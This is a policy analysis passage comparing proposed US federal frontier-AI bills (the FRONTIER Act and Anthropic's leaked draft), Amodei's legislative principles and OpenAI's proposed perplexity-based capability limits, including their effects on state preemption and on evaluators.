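The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require any company to pause at its own threshold. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. People who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. This power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever it had promised. However, it would cover only "present or impending" risk, while most thresholds in company frameworks are meant to trigger action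 earlier.

Competitor clauses would still be allowed in principle, as they are in California, but the Under Secretary might restrict them through the minimum requirements. The standard for evaluators makes the clauses harder to use, because evaluators weigh a model's benefits against its own risk rather than the risk it adds to that of models rivals have already released.

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing laws. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal act, and states could still protect children and regulate the people and businesses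 that use AI.

Supporters want one national standard, which Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, contrasts with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A single standard would help if the concern is that companies will compete to meet the weakest rules, but so would a federal minimum that left states free to go further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories that have tried several approaches, and preemption would end that experimentation on the three subjects covered. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft from the same sponsors the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

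The bill also appears to leave a gap in timing. It sets no later date for preemption, so states could lose their power to enforce these laws on the day it is enacted, while developers would have at least a year to publish federal frameworks. A drafter could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't seem to have had a floor vote since then. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then must be reintroduced.

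### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill also relied on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. To block a model, the department would have to ask a federal court and prove that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The bill's threshold for harm was the same as California's.

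Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves, with no license or official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If so, competition would weaken the audits meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Self-certification also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The company says it based the draft on that proposal.

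The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that the draft didn't mention the harm from not blocking it. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but only the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

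The draft does poorly under each reading. Regulators who wanted to learn from varied frameworks couldn't turn the lessons into rules, because the Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Those who distrusted the companies' promises would depend on evaluators whom nobody had vetted. The draft also sets a minimum so hard to enforce that it would do little to reassure a company worried about careless rivals. Hashim does consider its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Containment failures caused most of the pauses in the summer of 2026, so legislators could usefully borrow the provisions on them.

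*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had taken its threshold for harm from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. He compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers, and argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. He also promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

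The concern about abuse has some basis, given Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration earlier that year. Mowshowitz replies that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this, and guards against abuse with short time limits, written reasons and notice to Congress within three days. That seems the better compromise, because a company loses some weeks of sales if an order proves unjustified, whereas a court that takes the same weeks to decide may rule too late to prevent the harm.

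Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft in Congress. A revised version doesn't seem to have been public by early December.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: requirements to assess risk, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced development.

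Common risk assessments would help regulators compare companies, and embedded evaluators could see whether a company's conduct matches its promises. The limits on speed respond to competition, since they only make sense if rivals have to obey them too. Amodei's list therefore has something for each reading, and much more than the October draft did. How far each element would go depends on details that only a bill would settle. For instance, a speed limit needs a unit, and METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was so imprecise that a limit based on it would be very hard to enforce.

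Amodei also took a different position on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. Liability would partly make up for a legal minimum that proved too low, although it couldn't fully compensate victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceeded the company's assets.

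This comes six weeks after Anthropic's draft, which would have overridden several state laws. Amodei may have listened to the criticism, or he may have held this view all along and left the drafting to others. A new version of the bill would be the simplest way to find out. For now, the principles are outlined in an essay, and no legislator has put them into a bill under Anthropic's name.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

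On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

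Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word that came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is attractive as a legal measure because it is a single number, takes little computation and tends to improve as developers train larger models on more data.

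Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

A company could easily game a perplexity measure. Suppose a developer takes a model with a perplexity of 8 and has it spread half of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The correct word now gets about half the probability it had before, so perplexity roughly doubles to 16 and the model looks far less advanced. But the word it considers most likely hasn't changed, so the model is just as capable for a user who always takes its first choice.

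The point about reinforcement learning is more serious because it doesn't require anyone to cheat. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks, which needn't make it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model this way without breaking the rule. The resulting model might be better at hacking than a model with lower perplexity that hadn't been trained this way.

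The competitive reading recommends a common limit, and OpenAI deserves some credit for proposing one that would bind OpenAI itself. But the signaling reading raises the questions of who would run the test and on what version of the model. An outside body could provide some protection by choosing secret texts and testing the same copy that the company uses. Perplexity still wouldn't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which most frameworks try to measure. It might work better as a trigger for closer inspection than as the limit itself. The proposal is an invitation to other companies, not a bill, and no agreement had followed by December 5.

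### Whether leading companies are writing rules that suit them

Critics have reason to be suspicious when companies draft the laws meant to restrain them. Hashim reads the October draft as a sign that Anthropic's business interests won out over its concern for safety. Mowshowitz thought it suggested that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. OpenAI, too, published a blueprint for a federal law, in June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

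The record of which bills passed supports the critics up to a point. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. A rule that requires only existing practice costs the leading companies almost nothing, may burden their competitors, and lets legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's work on industries that forestall regulation suggests that this last effect may be the most valuable to a company.

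The companies' best answer is that they know which safeguards are possible. A legislator who ignored them might require a test that doesn't work or a level of security that nobody can reach. The laws also don't obviously protect the leading companies from new competitors, because SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues, and the FRONTIER Act does much the same.

How much a rule would hurt its author is more informative than who the author is. Overriding state law and making models hard to block would protect Anthropic, so legislators should want independent reasons for both. Embedded evaluators could expose the company's mistakes. A cap on the most advanced models would hurt the leading companies most, because their competitors could use the time to catch up. A proposal that would hurt its author is harder to call self-serving, unless the author expects it to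 fail and wants credit for making it. Anthropic could answer that suspicion by adopting the terms itself before Congress acts and writing them into the document that California can enforce.
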